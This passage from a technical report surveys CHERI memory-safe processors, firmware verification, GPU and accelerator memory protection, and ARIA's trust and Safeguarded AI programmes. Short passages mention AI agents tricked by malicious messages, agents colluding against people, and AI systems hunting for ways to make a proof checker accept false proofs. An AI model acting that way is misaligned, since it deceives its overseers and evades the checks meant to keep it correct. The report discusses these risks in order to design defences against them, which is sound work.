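The proof that the processor is correct is also unfinished. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the team had proved that arithmetic instructions, instructions that manipulate capabilities, and jumps that do not cause an exception leave the right values in the general registers. The team still had to verify memory accesses, exceptions and the program counter. This is a large gap, because CHERI works mainly by checking memory accesses and raising exceptions to stop invalid ones. The team had already found five bugs, one of which could give a capability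 the wrong bounds.

Nobody has made a CHERI-Mocha chip. lowRISC (2026) was looking for partners to take the design into production when it published the first version. A large multinational that lowRISC doesn't name is paying for its own study of two possible uses. CHERI-Mocha is a working prototype that chip makers could study, but it needs at least another year of work before they could safely build a product on it.

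### Firmware in memory-safe languages

Firmware developers can avoid memory errors without changing the processor. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, and its developers write the firmware in Rust. Rust checks the bounds of buffers and rejects most code that could use freed memory.

Caliptra's hardware is conventional. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, it has a 32-bit RISC-V core with PMP and 256 kilobytes each of instruction and data memory. Dedicated circuits provide some of its protection. For example, they erase the chip's secrets when it enters debug mode, so an owner who attaches a debugger can't simply read out the signing key. Capability checks on the firmware's pointers would not provide this protection.

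Rust suits a project like Caliptra, where developers can write a small body of code from scratch. It also did better than CHERI in Li and colleagues' comparison of Linux drivers. But the Rust compiler can't tell whether a write to a device register is legitimate, so firmware needs some sections marked "unsafe", in which the programmer is responsible for part of the checking. Amar and colleagues add that known compiler flaws let a malicious programmer break Rust's rules even outside those sections. Rust's developers promise protection against mistakes, but not against hostile code.

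### Firmware with a mathematical proof

Formal verification can rule out logic errors as well as memory errors, provided someone states the right property to prove. Until recently it was too expensive for most firmware. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took specialists years to verify.

AI tools have sharply reduced the work of formal verification in 2026. In October the company Harmonic extended its Aristotle system to C programs and to Verilog, a language for describing circuits. At a fusion laboratory in San Diego, Aristotle found several rare errors in circuits already in use, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*. In another test, researchers gave it a scientific paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours, it wrote a C program from the paper, produced a matching circuit design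 and proved that the two give identical results for every input.

Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several similar efforts. Anthropic and the company Theorem verified open-source software running on a RISC-V processor, and Theorem proved that a sandbox built on a small teaching operating system isolates the programs inside it. Another company is writing a formal description of the low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs so that it can prove GPU programs correct. Fonseca says that few people used to have the skill and time to verify a large open-source project, and that AI models have removed much of this barrier. He also warns their current prices are subsidised and may rise.

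### Whether firmware still needs CHERI

If all the firmware on a chip is written in Rust or has been proven memory-safe, CHERI's bounds checks have few errors left to catch. A company that uses CHERI still pays for a larger, slower core and depends on a small group of suppliers. *Just an observation*, a post to the seL4 mailing list, suggests formal verification as a way around possible patents on CHERI hardware.

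AI also weakens one of the main arguments for CHERI, which is that it can keep old C code in service. Amar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was often impractical for makers of cheap devices to rewrite such code. A tool that can translate code and prove that the new version behaves like the old one makes rewriting much more practical.

But a safe language or a proof covers only the code it is applied to. Firmware often includes components that suppliers deliver without source code, sometimes because a regulator has approved that exact version. If one of these components contains an overflow and shares memory with verified code, it can overwrite that code's data. A proof about software also assumes that the processor works as specified, and the bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex show that this assumption can be wrong.

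Compartments are more useful here than bounds checks because they protect verified code from other components. PMP can do this too, and may be enough for a root of trust with a handful of components from one developer. But it has only 16 regions, which makes it awkward to use when many components from different suppliers have to share data.

Each method can also strengthen the others. CHERIoT's switcher and loader are good candidates for proof because they are short and seldom change, and researchers are already working on verifying the system's trusted components. AI tools could help finish the proof of CVA6-CHERI by taking over the search for the smaller facts that Ploix and colleagues found by hand. lowRISC recommends combining safe languages, tools that look for errors in source code, and hardware protection.

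The case for CHERI is therefore weakest in a small root of trust like Caliptra, where one project controls all the code and can verify it. It is stronger in a board controller, which runs a lot of old C code from several companies and is exposed to the network. Board controllers usually run Linux, which CHERIoT is too small to support, so they would need a processor like CVA6-CHERI.

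## CHERI on GPUs and other accelerators

Roots of trust and board controllers manage an AI server, but accelerators do most of the AI computation. Digital Security by Design's direct work on accelerators was CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million project at Cambridge led by Timothy Jones and Theo Markettos. It cost about a thirtieth of what the programme spent on Morello.

*CAPcelerate*, a project poster by Markettos, Metzger and colleagues (2022), describes research on whether a GPU could use capabilities without losing much speed, and on what CHERI can do for security when the GPU has no capabilities. For the first question, the team built a GPU core with CHERI. For the second, they moved a GPU driver out of the operating-system kernel. Several of them also helped design CapChecker, which checks an accelerator's requests to read and write memory.

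### Memory errors in GPU programs

Programmers write most GPU code in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in similar languages that don't check bounds. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) identifies 45 out-of-bounds errors that NVIDIA's own checking tool had missed in 20 programs. Thirty of them had not been reported before.

Many of these errors appear only with certain inputs. In one fluid simulation, 256 threads each read an element of an array whose length depends on two numbers from the user. If the user sets both to 1, the array has 24 elements and most of the threads read past its end.

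Such errors can affect AI directly. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that used a buffer overflow on a GPU to make a machine-learning model less accurate. An error on the GPU can also expose data in CPU memory, because one of NVIDIA's compilers lets GPU code access the memory of the CPU program that started it.

### Why CHERI looked too expensive for GPUs

A GPU is fast because it runs many threads at once, each with its own registers. NVIDIA's GA100 has 128 cores, called streaming multiprocessors, and each can hold 64 groups of 32 threads, for a total of about 262,000 threads. A core switches to another group whenever one has to wait for memory, so it must keep every thread's registers on the chip. The registers use a large share of the chip's area and power.

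On a 32-bit machine, CHERI adds 33 bits to each register for the bounds, permissions and tag, an increase of 103%. In a core with 2,048 threads and 32 registers per thread, this adds about 270 kilobytes. GPUShield, an earlier form of GPU memory protection, avoids larger registers for this reason.

### How the Cambridge design saves space

In *CHERI-SIMT*, Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026) added CHERI to SIMTight, an open-source GPU core that runs on an FPGA. SIMT stands for "single instruction, multiple threads". The 32 threads in a group normally execute the same instruction at the same time on different data.

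Suppose a group of 32 threads is adding up the elements of an array. Thread 0 reads element 0, thread 1 reads element 1, and so on. The threads' pointers have different addresses but the same bounds and permissions, because they all point into the same array. The core can store this metadata once for the whole group, which takes 33 bits instead of 1,056.

The hardware does this automatically:

1. When a group writes to a register, the core compares the metadata from all 32 threads.
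2. If the metadata is the same, the core stores one copy.
3. If some threads hold identical metadata and the others hold plain numbers, the core stores one copy and a list of which threads it applies to.
4. If the metadata varies in any other way, the core stores all 32 versions in a larger memory. If that memory fills up, it moves some registers out to main memory.

The core compresses addresses separately, so irregular addresses don't stop it from compressing the metadata.

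Only one of the 14 test programs needed the fourth step. Its source code read from one array in some cases and from another in the rest. The compiler had merged the two reads into one, so threads in the same group held pointers to different arrays.

CHERI also adds instructions, and a GPU core would normally need circuits for them in each of its 32 lanes, the units that do the arithmetic for individual threads. Setting a capability's bounds takes about half as much logic as a 32-bit multiplier, but GPU programs seldom do it. Naylor and colleagues therefore put this instruction and a few other rare ones in a single unit that all the lanes share and that already handled division and square roots. Every lane keeps its own circuit for checking bounds, which is much smaller and in constant use.

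### What CHERI costs on a GPU

| Measure | CHERI without these savings | CHERI with them |
|---|---|---|
| Extra register storage | 103% | 14%, with 7% forecast |
| Extra on-chip memory of all kinds | 104% | 11% |
| Extra logic | 32% | 18% |
| Average slowdown | Not given | 1.6% |

Naylor and colleagues report cutting the logic that CHERI adds by 44%, from 32% to 18% of the original core. That is still a noticeable increase, but they expect a smaller percentage in a commercial GPU because it has more circuitry of other kinds.

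The 7% figure for register storage depends on a compiler change that nobody has made yet. None of the test programs used more than half of its registers for capabilities. If the compiler enforced that limit, the core would need half as much space for metadata.

The programs needed recompiling but no changes to their source code. They slowed down less than most CPU programs do under CHERI because GPU programs rarely follow chains of pointers through memory, and so rarely load or store CHERI's wider pointers. This is consistent with the result on Morello's CPU, where a language model ran only 1.3% slower.

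The team also rewrote the programs in Rust, whose software bounds checks slowed them by 34%. A compiler can remove a check if it can prove the access is always within bounds, but it could rarely do so here because the code did not specify how a thread's number relates to the length of an array.

The 34% figure doesn't apply to safe languages in general. The designers of Futhark, a language built around whole-array operations, report an average overhead of 6% for bounds checks on GPUs. The Rust version didn't enforce Rust's ban on several threads writing to the same memory, because CUDA-style programs routinely do this.

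### How far the GPU result goes

SIMTight is a 32-bit research core that runs at 180 MHz. Naylor and colleagues tested one core without caches, whereas an AI company's GPU has 64-bit addresses, over a hundred cores, several levels of shared cache, and units for multiplying matrices, which SIMTight lacks. The researchers expect that caches and more cores would not increase the slowdown much, but they have not tested this.

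The test programs were short routines such as sorting, making histograms and multiplying matrices, not complete AI models. The team considered only out-of-bounds access and left freed memory and untrusted software components for later work.

The optimised core makes one of its savings by fixing the bounds on executable code when a GPU program starts. This might also make compartments harder to implement. Designers would probably have to change it before one GPU program could contain code from suppliers who don't trust each other.

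No GPU maker had adopted CHERI when the paper appeared in March 2026. The result shows that larger registers are no longer a good reason to rule out CHERI, but a GPU maker would still have to find out how much overhead it adds to a full-size chip.

### Moving a GPU driver out of the kernel

A GPU driver is software on the host processor that sends work to the GPU and manages its memory. Part of the driver runs in the operating system's kernel, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. One Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines of code. According to Google, four of the nine previously unknown flaws that attackers used to gain extra privileges on Android in 2023 were in GPU drivers.

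In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues moved most of Morello's GPU driver out of the kernel. They assumed that an attacker might exploit a bug in the driver or hide malicious code in it before the driver reaches users.

The paper gives an example of a two-line backdoor. When a program calls the driver with a secret parameter, the driver changes the program's user ID to zero, which gives the program full control of the system. CHERI's bounds checks don't prevent this, because a driver inside the kernel, unlike one outside it, legitimately has access to the record that contains the user ID.

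Moving the driver is not enough if it can still make the GPU read any part of memory. The researchers therefore left the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory it can access, under the control of a small component in the kernel. The driver gets a capability for most of the GPU's control registers, but not those that set the page tables. Some GPU signals need an immediate response, so the driver's code for handling them runs in a restricted sandbox inside the kernel.

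The team compared two versions. In the first, the driver is an ordinary process with its own address space. Programs have to copy their messages to it, and Morello appears to discard its branch predictions each time it switches between a program and the driver. In the second, the driver and the programs share an address space, and capabilities isolate them from each other. A program can then pass the driver a capability for a message instead of copying the message.

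| Driver | Average slowdown, compute programs | Range, compute programs | Average slowdown, graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 7.9% | 0.1% to 48.2% | 5.5% |
| CHERI compartment | 6% | −0.2% to 36.6% | 5% |

These figures don't include the overhead of CHERI itself, because the researchers compared both versions with a driver in a kernel that already used capabilities.

The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program sends the GPU new work. The two worst-affected programs sent many short jobs and waited for each one to finish. AI training that keeps a GPU busy with long jobs might slow down very little, although the team didn't test any.

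Most of the security benefit comes from moving the driver, which doesn't require CHERI. An operator with ordinary servers could therefore get much of the protection without new processors, if someone adapted the driver. The CHERI compartment saved about two percentage points on compute programs. Capabilities also add bounds checks inside the driver and allow finer control over which GPU registers it can use.

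The experiment used a mobile GPU, with only one of Morello's four CPU cores switched on. The version of CheriBSD that supports shared address spaces didn't protect freed memory. Sharing an address space also makes Spectre-type attacks easier. The researchers propose a new processor register to prevent these attacks, but Morello lacks this register, so they could only imitate its effect on speed.

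The kernel also ended up with more code, because the researchers added about 4,500 lines to support the new driver, while the original driver had about 3,200. The comparison should be more favourable for data-centre GPUs, since their drivers are much larger and different drivers could share most of the added code.

### CapChecker

Many accelerators read and write main memory without going through the CPU. CHERI's checks happen inside the CPU, so they don't apply to these reads and writes. An accelerator could therefore read another program's data or overwrite a stored capability. Morello clears the capability tag whenever its GPU writes to memory, which prevents the GPU from creating valid capabilities but doesn't limit what it can read.

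Servers often have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts each device to certain pages of memory. A page is usually 4,096 bytes, so a device that can access one buffer can also access any other buffer on the same page.

Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, put a separate circuit called CapChecker between the accelerator and memory. The accelerator itself doesn't change. For example, an accelerator might multiply matrix A by matrix B and store the result in C:

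1. The CPU creates a capability for each of the three matrices and sends them to CapChecker over a connection that the accelerator can't use.
2. The accelerator asks to read an address in A. The request includes a task number and a buffer number.
3. CapChecker finds the capability for A in its table and checks the address and the permissions.
4. If the request is valid, it goes through to memory. Otherwise CapChecker blocks it and alerts the CPU.
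5. When the accelerator writes its results to C, CapChecker clears the tags on that memory, so the accelerator can't forge a capability.

If the accelerator reads past the end of A and into B, CapChecker blocks the request, even though the task is allowed to use B. This works only if the hardware shows which buffer each request is meant to access, for instance by having a separate connection for each matrix. Cheng and colleagues call this Fine mode.

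Some accelerators send all their requests through one connection. In Coarse mode, the driver puts the buffer number in the top eight bits of each address. A malicious program on the accelerator might be able to change those bits and access another of its own buffers. It couldn't access a different task's memory, because CapChecker identifies the task from the source of the request.

The team tested 19 simulated accelerators for jobs such as encryption, matrix multiplication and neural-network training. CapChecker slowed them by 1.4% on average. One program took 30% longer, but it ran for only a few thousand clock cycles. The checker could hold 256 capabilities and added about 15% to the circuit area of the test systems. Its size depends on how many buffers it tracks, so it would be a smaller fraction of a large accelerator.

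CapChecker doesn't suit GPUs because it relies on the CPU to allocate every buffer. Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and Google's TPUs, which manage memory in more complex ways. They suggest it could suit AI chips such as those from Cerebras, whose cores leave memory allocation to the CPU. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, April 2026) still listed support for dynamic memory management as future work.

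Naylor and colleagues point out two more problems with checking a GPU from outside. The checker can't easily match each of thousands of threads to the buffer it was meant to use, and it can't detect accesses to memory inside the GPU.

CapChecker also trusts the driver, which the Morello experiment treats as a possible attacker. A secure system might need both designs, with the trusted kernel controlling CapChecker's table, but these experiments tested them separately.

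Some of the same Cambridge researchers are also trying a different kind of capability for devices that don't support tags. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) uses a cryptographic code to show that a capability is genuine. An untrusted device can store such a capability but can't forge one without the key, and the system can cancel the capability by deleting the key. The researchers report a working version with full operating-system support that reaches the maximum data rate.

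### NVIDIA's GPUArmor

NVIDIA researchers have designed their own protection for GPU programs, called GPUArmor. It keeps pointers at 64 bits and stores their bounds in a separate table, so the registers don't have to be wider.

When a program allocates a buffer, GPUArmor records its address, its size and a random label. It puts the same label in the unused top bits of the pointer. Before each memory access, a new instruction finds the record, checks the bounds and compares the labels. When the program frees the buffer, GPUArmor changes the label in the record, so the old pointer no longer matches.

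This is similar to Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which is used in phones, but it needs one record per buffer instead of a label for every 16 bytes. For a 32-kilobyte buffer, the record takes 16 bytes, while the labels would take one kilobyte.

Searching the table for every access would be slow. Ibn Ziad and colleagues found that GPU programs use fewer than eight buffers at a time, even if they have allocated over a thousand, so a cache with eight entries can avoid most searches. In simulations of an NVIDIA GPU running 28 routines, the average slowdown was 2.3%. This excludes the overhead of fetching and issuing the new instructions, which was less than 5%.

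Most of those routines came from scientific computing. In a separate test that included matrix multiplication and a recommendation model, a version of GPUArmor that needs no recompiling slowed programs by 6% on average. A 16-entry cache reduced the average slowdown to below 4%.

GPUArmor always catches an access just past the end of a buffer. Its detection of some other errors depends on the labels, and with 126 labels available it catches 99.2% of them. It can't detect an overflow from one part of a buffer into another. This matters because CUDA programmers often divide one buffer among several data structures, and Ghosh and colleagues found such overflows. CHERI could catch them, but only if the software gave each part its own bounds.

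CHERI protects against forged pointers better than GPUArmor does, because an attacker can learn or guess a GPUArmor label, as with the labels used in phones. GPUShield is weaker than both. It can protect at most 128 buffers on recent systems and doesn't detect the use of freed memory, though its average slowdown was only 0.8%.

GPUArmor would be easier for NVIDIA to adopt than CHERI because existing CUDA programs and data formats could stay as they are. Like CHERI-SIMT, it was still a research design when its developers published it in February 2025.

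| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Average slowdown | Test system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI-SIMT | Buffers and pointers in GPU programs | Freed memory, which the team didn't test | 1.6% | One GPU core on an FPGA |
| Driver in a CHERI compartment | The kernel, from a faulty or malicious driver | Errors in programs on the GPU | 6% | Morello and a mobile GPU |
| CapChecker | Main memory, from programs on an accelerator | Memory inside the accelerator | 1.4% | Simulated small accelerators |
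| GPUArmor | Buffers in GPU programs, including freed ones | Overflows within a buffer, and a few other errors | 2.3% | Simulated NVIDIA GPU |

The slowdowns come from different programs and machines, so they don't show which design is fastest.

### Why memory protection doesn't show what a chip computed

If a company agreed to limit the computation it uses to train a model, and then exceeded the limit with a program that has no memory errors, the CHERI core would not trap, GPUArmor would detect no violation, CapChecker would allow every request and the driver would send work to the GPU as usual. None of these designs counts operations, identifies the model or signs a report.

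CapChecker comes closest, because all of an accelerator's requests to main memory pass through it. An engineer could add a counter to measure this traffic. But the prototype records only which buffers each task may use and whether the task has broken the rules. These records may not distinguish two different models of the same size, because both could use identical buffers.

The designs also assume that a machine's owner and users need protection from faulty or malicious software, but in an international agreement, the owner might be the one who wants to cheat. The owner normally controls the kernel, which both the driver experiment and CapChecker trust, and could also tamper with the hardware.

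None of these experiments protected the small processors that run a GPU's firmware, where an attacker could falsify what the GPU reports. These processors have far fewer registers than the GPU's main cores, so adding CHERI to them should take much less extra circuitry.

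## ARIA's programmes on trust, safe AI and AI hardware

CHERI gives outsiders no evidence of what a chip computed. ARIA funds work closer to that problem, including mathematical proofs about software and ways for AI agents to check each other's claims. It also pays for tests of new AI hardware. Only a small part of this funding is available for secure hardware.

### How ARIA chooses what to fund

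Parliament created ARIA as a research funding agency, and ARIA names DSIT as its sponsoring department. It runs programmes, which coordinate many projects over several years, and awards seeds, which are grants for single speculative ideas. Seed projects get less structure and money, according to ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024).

A programme director leads each programme and selects its projects. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a call for proposals, describes the process. Experts inside and outside ARIA review the proposals to inform the director's decision, which the director has to justify internally. ARIA expects a good proposal to have obvious strengths and weaknesses, and it considers the whole set of projects before making a final choice. Once a project starts, the team and the director talk at least every quarter and can change its goals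 or end it.

Directors can also change a whole programme quickly. In 2025, David Dalrymple was about to choose a team for the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, but thought he would probably reject every applicant. He told ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the selection immediately. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards, as Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

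ARIA's directors start with a goal and usually pay for several competing approaches, whereas Digital Security by Design began with a chosen technology and spent just over half its public money on the team that built one chip. Digital Security by Design also expected industry to contribute more than the government did, while ARIA covers all the costs of Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects.

ARIA's method makes it easier to drop a weak idea, but outsiders may find it harder to judge the results. Digital Security by Design had numerical targets that evaluators could check, whereas ARIA avoids short-term metrics for Scaling Trust's fundamental research and assesses each project separately.

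The programmes also differ in whether they pay for secure hardware at all:

| Work | Public money | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Trust: physical research strand | One centre at £2–3 million, plus smaller grants | Offers funding for it |
| Scaling Trust: Arena and software tools | Up to £10 million for the Arena, and £200,000 to £2 million per tools project | May use it |
| Seeds on trust | Up to £500,000 each | Invites proposals on it |
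| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Neither. It funds proofs about software, which could include firmware |
| Scaling Inference Lab | £50 million from ARIA, plus other government money | Neither. It tests AI hardware for cost and performance |

ARIA's most direct work on secure AI chips lies outside these programmes, in the reports it commissioned on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs).

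### Scaling Trust

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user, for instance by buying goods or arranging a delivery. It may have to deal with a stranger's agent. Scaling Trust is a £49.8 million programme to let agents do this safely without a shared platform that has access to everything. Its director is Alex Obadia, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Flashbots.

In ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), Obadia and the cryptographer Nicola Greco argue that AI is making it easier to find partners, negotiate with them and enforce agreements. They leave it to industry to make agents capable and aligned with their users. They think they can make progress on secure dealings even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

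One of their sample tasks gives two agents private data and rewards them for finding what the two sets have in common. An agent loses points if either side learns anything more. The agents could use secure hardware:

1. A secure enclave sends both agents an attestation of the code it is running.
2. Each agent checks that this is the comparison program they agreed on.
3. Each agent encrypts its data so that only the enclave can read it.
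4. The enclave compares the two sets, returns the items they share and erases the rest.

Both agents then have to trust the enclave's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the enclave's key. Alternatively, they could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method in which they exchange scrambled versions of their data and calculate the overlap from those, so they don't need a machine that both of them trust.

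ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but weaker than cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It suggests secure hardware for low-stakes dealings or as one of several layers of defence, and cryptography for high-stakes dealings if the calculation is small or the users can tolerate the delay. The thesis cites a paper on using a focused ion beam to extract secrets from antifuses, a kind of permanent on-chip memory that can hold keys.

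By this reasoning, an agreement between rival states about AI chips is a hard case, because the stakes are too high for ordinary secure hardware alone and a large training run is not a small calculation. Stronger hardware would help, and a few groups are working on it. ARIA mentions the Ethereum Foundation and the Trustless TEE initiative. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area that runs sensitive code.

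The thesis also acknowledges that the programme could do harm. Agents that know cryptography might use it to collude against people, and making the physical world easier to verify could also make surveillance easier.

### The Arena and the software tools

The Arena will be a physical space in Britain where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for attacking them. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and obey security rules, such as not leaking data.

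The initial prize pool is £8 million, and winners must publish their agents as open source to collect the money. ARIA offered up to £10 million over up to three years to build and run the Arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are now building it with ARIA. Its opening has slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, so there are no competition results yet.

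The tools track pays for open-source agents and components that competitors can build on. ARIA planned to fund four to six teams and listed four jobs for the software:

- Turn a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy.
- Negotiate a policy that both sides accept.
- Choose or design a protocol that carries out the policy.
- Report the outcome to the user in a form they can check.

ARIA expected to concentrate on the second and third. An agent that designs protocols might use a secure enclave, but the tools grants pay for software, not for better enclaves.

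ARIA has funded its first projects and now accepts proposals on a rolling basis. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, it was due to tell the first batch of rolling applicants its decisions on 30 November 2026. ARIA said it might make no awards in some rounds.

### Research on physical roots of trust

Scaling Trust offers money for secure hardware in one strand of its fundamental research, which it calls "Cyber-Physical Primitives". A primitive is a basic building block of a security system. The strand deals with questions such as how an agent can know that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory made a part in the way it claims. ARIA lists three topics:

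- **Verifiable physical processes:** readings of the physical world that the recipient can authenticate.
- **Physical trust anchors:** physical properties, such as DNA watermarks or tiny variations between chips, that serve as roots of trust for digital systems.
- **Trusted hardware:** secure enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware adapted to new uses, such as sensors that resist tampering.

Physically unclonable functions rely on manufacturing differences between chips, since no two are exactly alike even if they share a design. A circuit turns these differences into a response that is characteristic of one chip, and a copy of the chip gives a different response. The chip can use its response to recreate its private key each time it starts, so it doesn't have to keep the key in permanent memory, where an ion beam might expose it. This doesn't protect the key from faulty firmware that has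 access to it while the chip is running.

Tamper-resistant sensors could help the auditor from the first section, who could not rely on a board controller's power readings. If the sensor signed each reading itself, the controller could withhold a reading but not change it. The owner might still run a cable around the sensor, so the auditor would also need to inspect the wiring.

This use in AI servers is an extrapolation. ARIA's examples for the strand are sensors, manufacturing and biological samples, and it doesn't set protecting AI accelerators as a goal.

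The funding is also small. ARIA expected to give one research centre in this strand £2–3 million, at most 6% of the programme's budget. It might also fund exploratory projects at £100,000 to £300,000 each. The strand covers biology as well as electronics, so hardware may get only part of the money. This could pay for research and small prototypes, but not for a server chip like Morello. ARIA plans to give more to promising projects in mid-2027.

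### Discovery projects and seeds

Before launching Scaling Trust, ARIA paid for 14 short projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Each could receive up to £20,000, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, so together they cost at most £280,000. ARIA's stated interests included trusted hardware as a way for agents to work together safely.

The titles in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* suggest that the projects were mostly about other things. None mentions a processor, a secure enclave or firmware. These come closest to hardware:

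| Project | Lead |
|---|---|
| Trusted Molecular Memory: trust within hybrid computational systems | Larissa Pschetz, University of Edinburgh |
| Physical-Layer Trust: measuring interaction in distributed robotic systems | Suet Lee, Autodiscovery |
| Untrustworthy Things Everywhere: a challenge for securing industrial infrastructure | Awais Rashid, Hacktonics |
| Who am I? Digital identity in embodied AI | Mary Maller, Inversed Tech |

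Embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine, such as a robot. The projects could inform later work on checking machines, but £20,000 would cover little of the cost of designing a secure chip. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots gave a talk called "Hardness in silicon" at a workshop that ARIA held in October 2025 to shape the programme.

ARIA's seed funding is more open to hardware proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect lists "Hardware and Silicon Security" among the fields in which ARIA wanted seed proposals in 2026. The list also includes astrophysics, synthetic biology and the social sciences, so the invitation doesn't amount to a hardware-security programme.

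### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its basic idea is that people should not have to trust an AI system if they can check a proof that comes with its work. The AI might design a controller for an electricity grid, for example:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including what is uncertain about it.
2. They write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
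3. An AI system designs the controller and produces a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

This works because checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. Suppose a controller halves any error *x* each second. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*² then falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. Finding such a function for a real grid may be very hard, so an AI system would search for it.

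The proof applies only to the model and the specification, and either can be wrong. If the model of the grid leaves out a type of fault, a valid certificate does not cover how the controller will handle it. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people write and check specifications.

ARIA changed the aims and structure in two steps, first by stopping the machine-learning strand in 2025 and then by publishing a new thesis in May 2026:

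| | Original plan, 2024 | Current plan, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that AI can work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs | Make society more resilient by making verification faster and widening its reach |
| Strands | Scaffolding, machine learning, applications | Tooling, applications |
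| Use of £18 million | Training specialised AI models | More ambitious tools |

Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund. Ammann added that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme can still produce useful technology without that agreement, and it no longer depends on persuading governments to restrict how companies deploy AI.

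ARIA had committed all the tooling money by May 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams at universities including Oxford, York and Birmingham. They are defining mathematical languages for models, specifications and certificates, and together they aim to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Some of these projects have closed. Other teams are building software for storing and checking proofs, and for helping people supervise AI systems that write them.

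### Proofs for cybersecurity

The first large application is cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. ARIA wanted three to six "blue teams", funded at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build the components and a separate "red team" to attack them.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and picks its next target. The red team is necessary because a proof can be correct even when the specification omits something an attacker can use. Projects were due to start in September 2026, and applications for blue teams are still open.

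AI makes this plan plausible. The seL4 kernel has 9,300 lines of code and, according to ARIA, took about 27 person-years to verify, which is under 350 lines per person per year. ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, in which off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. AI verification tools have improved a good deal since then.

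ARIA's claim that proofs can favour defenders applies only to "pure cyber", its term for attacks that work by sending data to a system. ARIA estimates that these attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The claim excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels. These exclusions matter especially for AI chips, because a chip's owner could open the casing or tamper with a part before installing it.

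One suggested target is a runtime, or supporting program, that applies the idea behind CHERI in software. It puts each AI agent in its own compartment and gives it unforgeable tokens, called capabilities, for the tools, files and network connections it may use. An attacker who tricks the agent with a malicious message can still make it do only what those tokens allow. ARIA suggests building the runtime on the seL4 kernel, which already controls access with capabilities. The proposal doesn't require a CHERI processor, so its security would depend on the kernel and the ordinary hardware beneath it.

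ARIA also wants proofs about the software that runs AI models, for instance that one customer cannot read another's data or that nobody can alter a model's weights. Another sample target is a proof that every output must pass through a fixed series of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. This proof would not show that the checks recognise every dangerous output.

### Whether Safeguarded AI verifies hardware or firmware

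In its cybersecurity call, ARIA includes "boot/attestation chains" among the components it considers valuable, which could cover the firmware that starts an AI server and reports what it is running. But none of the call's six detailed examples is a boot chain, and the example on TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, explicitly excludes hardware and side channels from the proof.

ARIA says it hopes to eventually extend proofs from source code to compiled programs, then to the instruction set and finally to the circuit design. It wants to do this because a compiler bug can turn correct source code into a faulty program, and a correct program can still fail on a faulty processor. It says existing tools can't yet do this, partly because many instruction sets have only written descriptions that engineers can interpret differently.

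The proofs about Morello's instruction set and the CHERIoT circuit would be useful starting points for ARIA's teams, but both came from outside Safeguarded AI.

In an appendix, Ammann lists verifying processors and verifying firmware against hardware models as possible applications, alongside vaccine supply chains, weather prediction and many other examples. Neither her thesis nor the cybersecurity call identifies a funded project that verifies hardware or firmware.

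Safeguarded AI may still help indirectly. ARIA requires the cybersecurity teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which would let a rival government check the claims for itself. It also wants a verified proof checker that can withstand AI systems searching for ways to make it accept false proofs. Using AI to verify a security chip's firmware would require such a checker.

### The Scaling Inference Lab

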